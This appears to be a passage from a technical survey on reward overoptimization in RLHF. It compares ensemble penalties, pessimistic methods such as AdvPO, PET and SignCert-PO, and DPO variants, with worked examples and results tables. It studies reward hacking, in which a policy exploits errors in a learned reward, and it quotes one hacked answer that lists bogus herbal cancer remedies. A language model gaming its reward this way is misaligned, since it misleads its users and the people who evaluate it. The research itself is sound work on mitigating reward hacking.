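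A penalty on disagreement can be largest where the average score is most reliable, because disagreement reflects only the ensemble members' individual errors, which averaging reduces. The table applies Afrin and Shihab's formulas to two ensembles of ten members each.

| Ensemble | Shared error variance | Individual error variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Penalty, λ = 0.5 |
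|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse members | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| Similar members | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The diverse ensemble's average is more accurate, but its penalty is eight times as large. A developer who makes an ensemble more diverse and keeps λ the same may therefore make the policy more conservative even though the reward estimates have become more accurate.

The right size for the penalty depends on what the ensemble members' scores represent. The adversary formula treats each score as a possible value of the true reward, so it counts the full variance of the scores as uncertainty. If the scores are independent, noisy measurements of the true reward, the average of ten scores has a tenth of the variance of a single score, so λ should be about a tenth as large. Real ensembles fall between these two cases because their members share some errors but not others.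 Developers therefore have to choose λ by testing the trained policy with a gold reward model or human judges.

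## Optimising against the worst plausible reward model

Penalising each response for its own uncertainty gives every response its lowest plausible reward, even when no single reward function could give them all such low rewards. Suppose the comparisons leave open whether labellers like long answers, so an extra paragraph might raise or lower the reward by one point. A policy writes one paragraph more than the reference model on one prompt and one paragraph less on another. Separate penalties take a point off both answers. But if extra length lowers the reward, the shorter answer gains the point that the longer one loses, and vice versa, so the policy's average reward is the same whatever labellers prefer.

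The alternative is to choose the policy with the highest average reward under the worst single reward function that fits the data. With an ensemble, this means finding the one member that gives the whole policy its lowest average, instead of the lowest-scoring member for each response. This is never more pessimistic than penalising each response separately, because the same reward function must score every response. It still penalises the systematic changes typical of overoptimization, such as adding a paragraph to every answer. However, an average can hide individual failures. In the example, one of the two users gets a worse answer whichever length labellers prefer.

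### A guarantee for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the joint approach works when the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r = θᵀz. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit the weights to n comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which gives the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂.
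2. Average ΔΔᵀ over the comparisons, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' features. The result, Σ, records which directions the data tested. It is essentially the Hessian from the Laplace approximation without the prior.
3. Form a confidence region from all weights θ with √((θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f. The region is narrow in directions that the data tested often and wide in the others.
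4. Value each policy by its lowest average reward over the region. If z̄ is the average of its responses' features and z₀ is a fixed reference point, this value is θ̂ᵀ(z̄ − z₀) − f·√((z̄ − z₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z̄ − z₀)).
5. Choose the policy with the highest value.

The size of the region is

f = (C/γ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where C is an unspecified constant and δ is the accepted chance that the region misses the true weights. γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take for any pair of responses, so it is tiny if reward differences can be large. (The method also adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ when Σ has no inverse.)

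The proof is short. If the region contains the true weights, the chosen policy's true average reward is at least its pessimistic value. That value is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic value, because the method chose the maximum. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by no more than the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values, which is at most

2f · √((z̄\* − z₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z̄\* − z₀))

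where z̄\* is the best policy's average features. The square root measures coverage. It is small if the comparisons often varied in the direction that separates the best policy from the reference point. If it stays bounded as the dataset grows, four times as many comparisons halve the guaranteed shortfall. Only the best policy needs good coverage. Bad policies can lie far outside the data, because poor coverage only lowers their pessimistic values. If the data do not cover the best policy, the same bound holds relative to any policy they do cover.

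Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor.

### An accurate estimate with a bad policy

Ordinary training has no such guarantee, even with unlimited data. In Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, one prompt has four possible responses with two relevant features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between responses A and B, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison is between B and C, which differ only in the first feature.

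C is better than B, but the labeller prefers B with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When the labeller prefers B, that single label is the only evidence about the first weight, and the fit raises this weight to the maximum allowed by the paper's limit on the size of the weights, about 1.36. The table shows the result for 10,000 comparisons, assuming the second weight is exactly right and f is 0.03.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Pessimistic reward |
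|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.90 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.00 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The estimate is accurate in the sense that matters for ordinary training. Its root-mean-square error on the reward differences in the dataset is only 0.024, because the badly wrong difference appears once in 10,000 pairs. But a greedy policy chooses response A and loses a full point of reward compared with D. More comparisons between A and B reduce the average error without changing this choice. The pessimistic policy chooses D, even though the dataset contains no comparisons with D. D's reward depends on only one weight, which the comparisons between A and B determine.

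Pessimism can still lead to a worse choice in small samples. With 500 comparisons, f would be about 0.13, which would lower D's reward to −0.03 and make the policy choose C instead. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example 100 times for each of several dataset sizes from 10 to 500. Average loss shrank as the data grew for the pessimistic policy but not for the greedy one.

### What breaks for a neural reward model

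The proof holds only if the region contains the true weights, and a neural reward model may have no such weights. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed and that the true reward is exactly linear in them. In practice, training on comparisons usually changes the features along with the last layer. If the features miss something labellers care about, no last-layer weights give the true reward, and even the lowest reward in the region may exceed the true reward.

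They also derive an error bound for smooth nonlinear reward functions. The bound includes a term that grows with the function's curvature and does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove this term.

The guarantee is also too loose to set the size of the region. With 4,096 features, 50,000 comparisons and reward differences of at most 3, γ is 0.045 and f is more than 6 times C. Unless C is small, the region then allows typical errors on the training pairs that exceed any possible reward difference. Developers therefore have to tune the region's size, which leaves the probability that it contains the true reward unknown.

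Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF acts as a rough form of pessimism. For reinforcement learning in general, *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes staying close to the data as a trivial special case of uncertainty-aware pessimism.

### AdvPO

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) turns the joint approach into a training method for language models, called adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). AdvPO uses the last-layer features of an ordinary trained reward model and searches a region of last-layer weights θ around the trained weights θ̂, defined by √((θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂)) ≤ b. The policy maximises its advantage over a set of reference responses under the weights in that region that make this advantage lowest,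 minus the usual KL penalty. The reference responses can be good human-written answers or samples from the starting model.

The search for the worst weights has an exact solution. If g is the policy's average features minus the average features of the reference responses, the worst weights are

θ̂ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO scores every response with these weights. Suppose there are two features, M has the entries 101 and 5 on its diagonal, both learned weights are 1, and b is 1. If the policy has moved one unit from the references in each feature, the worst weights are 0.98 for the first feature, which is well tested, and 0.56 for the second. The policy can still gain from the second feature, but only about half as much. Both g and the worst weights change as the policy changes.

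M sums zzᵀ over all responses in the dataset, whereas Zhu and colleagues' method sums ΔΔᵀ over all pairs. If both responses in 100 pairs cite sources, M includes 200 responses with citations. This makes the weight on citations appear well known, although none of these comparisons shows whether labellers like citations. Zhang and colleagues justify their region with a theorem about infinitely wide networks, and the theorem's error bound includes an additional constant.

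The AdvPO experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models for both policy and reward, with labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On both dialogue and summaries, PPO's gold reward eventually fell, while AdvPO kept it high and stayed closer to the reference model. AdvPO's uncertainty estimate rose as the learned reward moved away from the gold reward, but on summaries the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise consistently.

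The researchers then trained reward models on human comparisons and used GPT-4 and human labellers to judge the policies' answers. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, with ties making up the rest.

| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75.0% / 18.0% |
| PPO with the reference reward subtracted | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55.0% / 39.0% |
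| Separate penalties, same kind of uncertainty estimate | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67.0% / 30.0% |
| Separate penalties, ensemble of three 3B models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77.0% / 20.0% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74.0% / 17.0% |

AdvPO beat every alternative, including separate penalties, but much of its lead on summaries comes from the reference responses. It led plain PPO by 57 percentage points, and PPO with the references' reward subtracted by 16. The subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, since the references' reward doesn't depend on the policy, so it probably helped by making training more stable. AdvPO also beat its own version without references by 57 points. Without references, g is the policy's entire average feature vector, and the penalty falls partly on features that all responses to a prompt share. AdvPO differs from separate penalties in both its use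 of references and its form of pessimism, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the joint search contributes.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), the method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changes the reward model before policy training begins. It looks for a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives the lowest possible advantage to the responses that score best under it. The fine-tuning minimises

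average reward of selected responses − average reward of reference responses + μ · (loss on the comparisons)

where μ sets how closely the reward model must keep to the data. The experiments used a μ of 10. Starting from an ordinary reward model, PET repeats three steps:

1. For each prompt in a batch, generate 64 responses with the supervised starting model and select the one with the highest current reward.
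2. Generate a reference response with the same model at a lower temperature, which makes its output less random.
3. Update the reward model to reduce the objective above.

Lowering a reward increases the loss only slightly unless the comparisons support that reward. Adversarial training is often unstable because the policy and the reward model both keep changing. PET avoids training a policy at this stage because best-of-n with the current reward model already achieves the highest average reward possible for best-of-n selection from the same responses.

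The paper proves a guarantee similar to Zhu and colleagues', without requiring linear rewards. If the network can represent the true reward, best-of-n with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as the best covered best-of-n policy. The guarantee assumes that fine-tuning finds the exact minimum, and its error bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

In the main experiments, 1-billion-parameter Pythia models summarised Reddit posts, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the summaries with human-written ones. With best-of-64, the win rate rose from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model to 39.2% with PET. PPO gave a more complicated picture:

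| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | KL divergence | Without KL penalty: win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse that usually follows removal of the KL penalty. But the resulting policy was only 0.6 points better than ordinary PPO with the penalty, so PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. When the penalty was kept, PET made the result worse, which supports the paper's argument that combining the two can be too cautious.

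The theory doesn't explain why PPO succeeded without a penalty. Best-of-64 sampling can reach a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the model that generates the responses, while the PPO policy reached 114. So PET had never lowered the rewards of most responses that such a distant policy might generate.

On film reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment, PET with PPO and no KL penalty scored 98.3%, while ordinary PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8%. The model that labelled the training data also produced these scores. They measure only sentiment, so they wouldn't show whether removing the KL penalty had made the reviews repetitive or incoherent.

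### Pessimism about preferences

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) extends pessimism to models that predict which of two responses people prefer without scoring each response separately. Unlike a single reward function, such a model can represent cycles in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An earlier version, *P3O*, points out that most methods ignore the uncertainty of a preference function learned from fixed data. Gupta and colleagues propose pessimistic objectives that they prove are robust to overoptimization, and two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO.

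Suppose two preference functions fit the data equally well. One gives answer A a 90% chance of beating a reference answer and the other gives it 30%, while answer B gets 60% and 55%. Optimising against the worst case selects B, even though A has the higher average. Win probabilities have no arbitrary constant, and a mistaken one can't exceed 100%, whereas a mistaken reward can be arbitrarily high. However, the model can only evaluate a response by comparing it with another.

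### Updates that might point the wrong way

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) return to judging each response separately but focus on the direction of the update. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), builds on a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The sign of a response's advantage determines whether the update makes that response more or less likely, so an error that flips the sign changes the response's probability in the wrong direction.

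For a linear last layer, the smallest change in the weights that flips the sign of response j has the size

ρⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖zⱼ − z̄‖

where Aⱼ is the advantage and z̄ is now the group's average features. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/ρⱼ, which gives the worst-case advantage if the weights can change by up to ε. It sets ε separately for each batch, so that a chosen share of responses falls below it. In one experiment this share was 40%.

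The multiplier is negative for these responses, and SignCert-PO does not clip it at zero. The table shows a group of four responses with ε = 0.5.

| Response | Advantage | Distance from average features | Smallest change that flips the sign | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, typical | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Good, unusual | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Bad, unusual | −1 | 4 | 0.25 | −1 | 1 |
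| Bad, typical | −2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | −1 |

SignCert-PO favours the unusual response with a good score less, as intended. But it also raises the probability of the unusual response with a bad score by as much as that of the best response in the group. An ordinary pessimistic penalty would count against both unusual responses. Ono and colleagues deliberately treat such responses as lying on the other side of the average, but they don't compare this rule with one that sets negative multipliers to zero.

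A shared worst-case reward, as in AdvPO, corrects all of the policy's responses along one direction, but the size of each correction depends on how far the response's features lie along that direction. The argument that a single direction prevents the method from distinguishing reliable from unreliable responses therefore overstates the problem. However, a shared correction does ignore whether a small change would flip a particular response's advantage.

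In the experiments, gold evaluators labelled the training pairs and compared the policies' answers with reference answers. The table shows win rates on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. BSPO restricts the policy to behaviour the data support.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
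|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| GRPO variant | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble with penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

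SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. Its lead was large for the smallest Pythia model and for the smaller Qwen model on AlpacaFarm, but within the variation between training runs for both 3-billion-parameter settings. The researchers used smaller models in the ensemble to keep its total size comparable, but larger ones did not improve the ensemble's result on summaries with the smallest Pythia model. They selected every method's settings by the gold win rate, which a developer with a fixed preference dataset couldn't do.

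Measurements during training support the explanation based on signs. With the smallest Pythia model, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% under the GRPO variant but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had only 116,000 training pairs, and less as the data grew. It doesn't directly address errors in size, so one greatly overrated response can still raise the group average and flip the signs of the others' advantages.

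### Assumptions and running costs

| Method | Reward errors it allows for | Extra work | Use of the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | Errors in the last layer, larger in directions with few examples | 45–53% more time per training step | To build M before policy training |
| PET | Any error the network can correct while still fitting the comparisons | 64 generated and scored responses per prompt during reward fine-tuning | Throughout reward fine-tuning |
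| P3O and PRPO | Errors in a learned preference function or reward | An opponent for each response when using a preference function | To train the preference or reward model |
| SignCert-PO | Errors in the last layer, equally large in every direction | About 1% more time per training step at most | None after reward training |

The times come from Ono and colleagues' summarisation runs with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. SignCert-PO needs little computation because it ignores which directions the comparisons tested. In the example with diagonal entries of 101 and 5, moving three units along the first feature gives a Laplace uncertainty of 0.30 and moving three units along the second gives 1.34, but SignCert-PO assigns both moves the same uncertainty. Ono and colleagues show that replacing their fixed distance with the Laplace Hessian would correct this, but the change would require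 the reward model's training data, which a developer using someone else's reward model often doesn't have.

PET can correct errors in the features as well as in the last layer, because its fine-tuning can change the whole network. But it searches for overrated responses only among those the starting model generates. AdvPO and SignCert-PO evaluate the current policy's responses throughout training, but they can't correct for anything the features don't capture. Like ensembles, all these methods miss errors shared by every reward function they consider.

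The studies' results also conflict on whether pessimism can replace the KL penalty. PET's 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy did best on summaries without the penalty. In Ono and colleagues' experiments with a model of the same size on the same task, SignCert-PO reached 60.0% with β at 0.01, but its gold reward collapsed when they lowered β to 0.001.

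## Training on the fixed data without reinforcement learning

Most of the cautious methods described so far score new responses that the policy or its starting model generates. A policy can also learn from stored responses alone, as in standard DPO. This training is simpler and takes less compute, but the stored responses determine the policy's new answers only indirectly.

### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

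An early approach keeps the reward model but uses it only to score stored responses. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, scored about 100,000 responses, rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways:

- Filtering imitates only responses with a reward above 0. The loss is −log π(y|x) for those and zero for the rest.
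- Reward-weighted regression imitates every response, with the loss −exp(r/T) · log π(y|x). They set T to 5.
- Conditioning writes the reward into the prompt, so the loss is −log π(y|x, r). At test time, the prompt specifies a reward of 5.

Reward-weighted regression has the closest link to theory, because it would have the same solution as the usual training objective if the stored responses came from the reference model and T equalled the KL coefficient β. In practice it did worst, with an average GPT-4 score of 5.62, against 6.05 for filtering, 6.45 for plain supervised fine-tuning, 7.02 for PPO and 7.06 for conditioning. Human judges also put it last but, unlike GPT-4, ranked filtering above supervised fine-tuning.

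Most rewards lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so a very good response got a weight of 1.65 and a very bad one still got 0.61, which may explain this result. The data included rejected responses from the preference datasets, and the policy learned to imitate those too. Conditioning lets the policy learn from bad responses without imitating them at test time, and it used far less compute than PPO. None of the three methods accounts for how reliable a reward is.

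### How DPO favours responses that nobody compared

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show what this leaves open. A prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The reference model gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%. The dataset holds one comparison, in which A beat B, so the DPO loss is

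log( 1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β )

This is lowest when B has a probability of zero, whatever the probability of A. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time fits the data as well as one that always gives A. The mixed policy's average true reward is 0.50, below the reference model's 0.675, and C's probability has risen from 10% to 50% even though C doesn't appear in any comparison.

The solution that training finds depends on how responses share parameters. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score and lower B's, and C's probability would fall. But language models build responses out of shared tokens. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues analyse a simple model that picks each word independently in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). Suppose the model's vocabulary is "the", "dog", "ran" and "sat", all equally likely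 at first, and a labeller prefers "the dog ran" to "the dog sat". Training raises the score of "ran", lowers the score of "sat" by the same amount and doesn't change the scores of the other two words.

| Sentence | Probability at the start | After each score has moved by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the dog ran | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| the dog sat | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| ran ran ran | 1.6% | 46.7% |

The probability of the preferred sentence rises slightly at first, peaking at 2.2%, and then falls as training continues. The loss falls throughout because the rejected sentence loses probability faster.

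Fisch and colleagues also prove a more general result for datasets in which no response wins one comparison and loses another. If each response has its own parameter, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred one has any probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can then go to text outside the dataset. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't rule it out. As with an item that has won all its comparisons, this happens because a single label pushes the difference in rewards towards infinity.

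### Losses that use an uncertainty estimate

Write h(y) for β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the reward that the policy implies for a response. DPO makes its largest updates on pairs where h contradicts the label, and many of those labels may be wrong. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore bring in an uncertainty u from a separate ensemble of reward models. Subtracting u from the reward and repeating the DPO derivation gives

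−log σ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) + u⁺ − u⁻ )

If only the preferred response is uncertain, with u⁺ = 1, the first update on the pair is about half its normal size. If both responses are equally uncertain, the two terms cancel and the pair counts in full. To prevent this, Houliston and colleagues multiply the reward by exp(−u/τ) instead, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss becomes

−log σ( exp(u⁺/τ) · h(y⁺) − exp(u⁻/τ) · h(y⁻) )

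The paper describes its uncertainty factors as weakening the updates on uncertain pairs, but at first they strengthen them. Both implied rewards start at zero, so initially the factors only enlarge the gradient, by 30% for a response of average uncertainty at the paper's middle setting. The updates weaken later, because the loss levels off at a smaller implied reward. The factors also shrink negative rewards towards zero, which favours bad responses that are uncertain.

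On 500 dialogue prompts, a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 policy scored an average of 0.099 with the multiplied version, 0.021 with the subtracted version and −0.001 with ordinary DPO, each with a standard error of about 0.01. The same ensemble supplied both the scores and the uncertainties, and one published example shows that the scores can be unreliable. When asked which herbs cure cancer, one of the cautious policies listed supposed remedies that included "Lampshade". The ensemble scored this answer higher (3.1) than the dataset's preferred answer (0.6), which warns against using herbs. The ensemble's members disagreed about equally on the two answers, so their disagreement didn't reveal the mistake either.

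**Distilling reward models.** Fisch and colleagues first fit an ordinary reward model and then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences. For two stored responses, the loss is

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − h(y₁) + h(y₂) )²

The target is finite, so the rejected response keeps some probability. With the true rewards and β at 1, the policy would make A 1.65 times as likely as B. But C could still have any share of the probability, because the proof that distillation finds the best policy holds only if the training pairs cover all possible responses.

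The pessimistic version uses a set of reward models and adds a penalty:

lowest distillation loss over the set + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The KL divergence here is in the opposite direction from the usual one. It averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of those responses approaches zero. In the example, a small γ keeps C at 10%.

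Fisch and colleagues derive this loss from optimisation against the worst reward model in the set, but the two methods are not always equivalent. Suppose one reward model favours long answers and another favours short ones equally strongly. The reference model then does best in the worst case, whereas minimising the loss with a small γ leads to a policy that matches one of the two reward models. The methods are equivalent if the set also includes mixtures of its members.

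The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. They used a gold reward model to label pairs of summaries, then built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The ensemble had five reward models, trained on subsets with different length preferences. When shorter summaries won at least half the comparisons, although the gold model generally scored longer ones higher, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a finite target for each pair. The ensemble usually did best in these cases. When longer summaries won more than 60% of comparisons, distilling a single reward model worked best.

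The ensemble benefited because the researchers knew which bias to vary. An ensemble made from different stages of one training run brought no gain. On dialogue data without an added bias, the ensemble version won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

**Counting comparisons.** Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, adjust a finished DPO policy without retraining it. They lower each response's reward by an uncertainty κ, which multiplies its probability by a simple factor:

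π_robust(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(−κ(x, y)/β)

κ comes from the graph of comparisons, in which each response is a point and the number of comparisons between two responses is the strength of their link. Suppose labellers compared A with B 100 times and B with C four times. Up to a constant, κ is 0.18 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.33 for C. With that constant at 1 and β at 0.1, C becomes nearly five times less likely relative to A.

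The proof requires comparisons that link all the responses to a prompt, so it doesn't cover prompts with unlinked responses, where DPO most needs improvement. If nobody compared C with anything, the formula taken literally gives C a κ of zero, so it penalizes A and B but not C.

In a grid world, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced constraint violations by 73%. The language model test reweighted the outputs of a 500-million-parameter model with a score based on the model's own margin between the two responses, not on comparison counts. Accuracy was 58% before and after, and the 95% confidence interval of 48% to 67% includes chance.

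Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, address uncertainty in the labels with a method called UAPO. It learns an anchor for each prompt, a reward level that should lie above the losing response and below the winning one. The anchor has to depend on the prompt because a fixed one would put some responses on the wrong side. The loss compares each response with the anchor instead of with another response, so UAPO can also train on unpaired responses. The researchers report that UAPO was more robust than other methods when they swapped the winner and loser in 40% of the training pairs. This experiment tests robustness to label noise but doesn't test the effect of responses missing from the data.

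### Losses that only regularise

Caution doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. Liu and colleagues start with a policy that does as well as possible against an adversarial reward model. The adversary tries to fit the comparisons while giving the policy a low reward relative to some baseline responses. The derivation of a usable loss has three steps:

1. Under mild conditions, the adversary can choose its reward first, and the policy then takes the exact solution for that reward.
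2. With this solution, the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is β log Z(x). The baseline's average reward is β log Z(x) plus the average of h over the baseline responses.
3. Subtracting the second from the first leaves minus the average of h, and only the log π(y|x) part of h changes during training.

The adversary's whole problem therefore becomes a loss for the policy, with η as the weight on the adversary's second aim:

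DPO loss − ηβ · average of log π(y|x) over the baseline responses

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which developers had already combined with DPO for practical reasons. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). They prove, without assuming linear rewards, that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover. If the baseline responses come from the reference model, the added term is equivalent to Fisch and colleagues' penalty. The preferred responses in the dataset can also serve as the baseline.

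The table applies the losses to the three-response example, with β at 1 for distillation.

| Loss | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.675 |
| DPO | any share above 0 | 0% | the rest | 0 to 1 |
| Distillation of the true rewards | 1.65 times B | any share above 0 | the rest | 0 to 0.81 |
| The same with a small γ | 56% | 34% | 10% | 0.73 |
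| RPO, imitating the winner | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| RPO, if the labeller had chosen B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

RPO reaches the best result by treating a single label as completely reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller would choose B 38% of the time, and the policy would then be worse than the reference model. Imitation keeps the policy close to the stored responses, but it doesn't show which of their labels are reliable. In experiments that repeated the training of two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, RPO consistently did better than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Among Fisch and colleagues' methods, however, DPO with the penalty but without distillation did no better than distillation.

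Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak and add one based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This changes the implied reward from β log w to β(w + log w), so the loss is

−log σ( β(w⁺ + log w⁺) − β(w⁻ + log w⁻) )

Suppose β is 1 and the reward of a rare response is 10 points too high. The response's probability rises about 22,000-fold under the KL penalty alone, but only about 9-fold with the χ² term. Huang and colleagues prove that the method is robust to overoptimization if the data cover the comparison policy. But a new penalty on w doesn't supply missing comparisons, so in the three-response example, the loss is still lowest when B has zero probability, and C is still unconstrained unless something else limits the rewards that the policy can imply.

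### The gap between offline and online training

Policies that sample new responses during training usually do better than those that learn only from stored ones, even when both rely on the same human labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two with the IPO loss on four datasets. The online policy generated its own pairs, and a preference model fitted to the stored comparisons labelled them. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally had a higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried many offline settings and hardly tuned the online runs.

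Neither the diversity nor the quality of the stored responses convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training, and larger policies didn't close it. Offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. Training on responses similar to those of the starting model did help, and this resembles the first stage of online training.

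Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of this gap to the separate preference model that online methods use. Trained from the same starting network on the same data, this model predicted preferences on new responses more accurately than the rewards implied by a DPO policy did. Unlike the separate model, the DPO policy could also memorise randomly flipped labels.

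Their method, DP3O, passes the separate model's knowledge to the policy without generating anything. If p̂ is that model's probability for the recorded choice and p is the policy's, the loss is

−[ α + (1 − α)p̂ ] · log p − (1 − α)(1 − p̂) · log(1 − p)

At α = 1, this loss is DPO's, and the difference in implied rewards that minimizes it is infinite. At α = 0 and p̂ = 0.7, that difference is 0.85. The softer target reflects disagreement among labellers (aleatoric uncertainty), but it still does not determine the probability of responses that were never compared.

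The table shows results for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Each win rate is an average over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses. A 7-billion-parameter gold model judged the comparisons. Iterative DPO generates and labels new pairs in three rounds.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped | Training time, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
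| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Distillation of rewards | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closes only half of the gap, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO made the policy far worse than its starting model, because each round trained on new pairs labelled by a nearly useless preference model. Fresh responses therefore help only if the model that labels them is good enough, and offline training limits the damage when it is not.

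### Does conservative DPO make later training riskier?

Developers can also train a policy offline and then continue online. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo and colleagues report that more conservative offline training leads to more reward hacking online. They trained DPO policies with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then optimised each against an ensemble of reward models on mathematics problems. They argue that a high β narrows the policy's range of responses, that the reward models disagree more about responses in this range, and that the policy then exploits the disagreement.

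The measurements don't support that explanation. The three DPO policies had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their output is), between 0.81 and 0.82. During online training, the most conservative policy became slightly more varied. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two, although the paper concludes that responses outside that data were to blame.

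According to the proposition, entropy falls as β rises, but its proof leads to the opposite conclusion. Neither is true in general, because the derivation leaves out the reference model's probabilities. In this report's first example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, entropy is 0.96 at β = 1, rises to 1.06 at β = 3, then falls toward 0.94 as β grows without limit.

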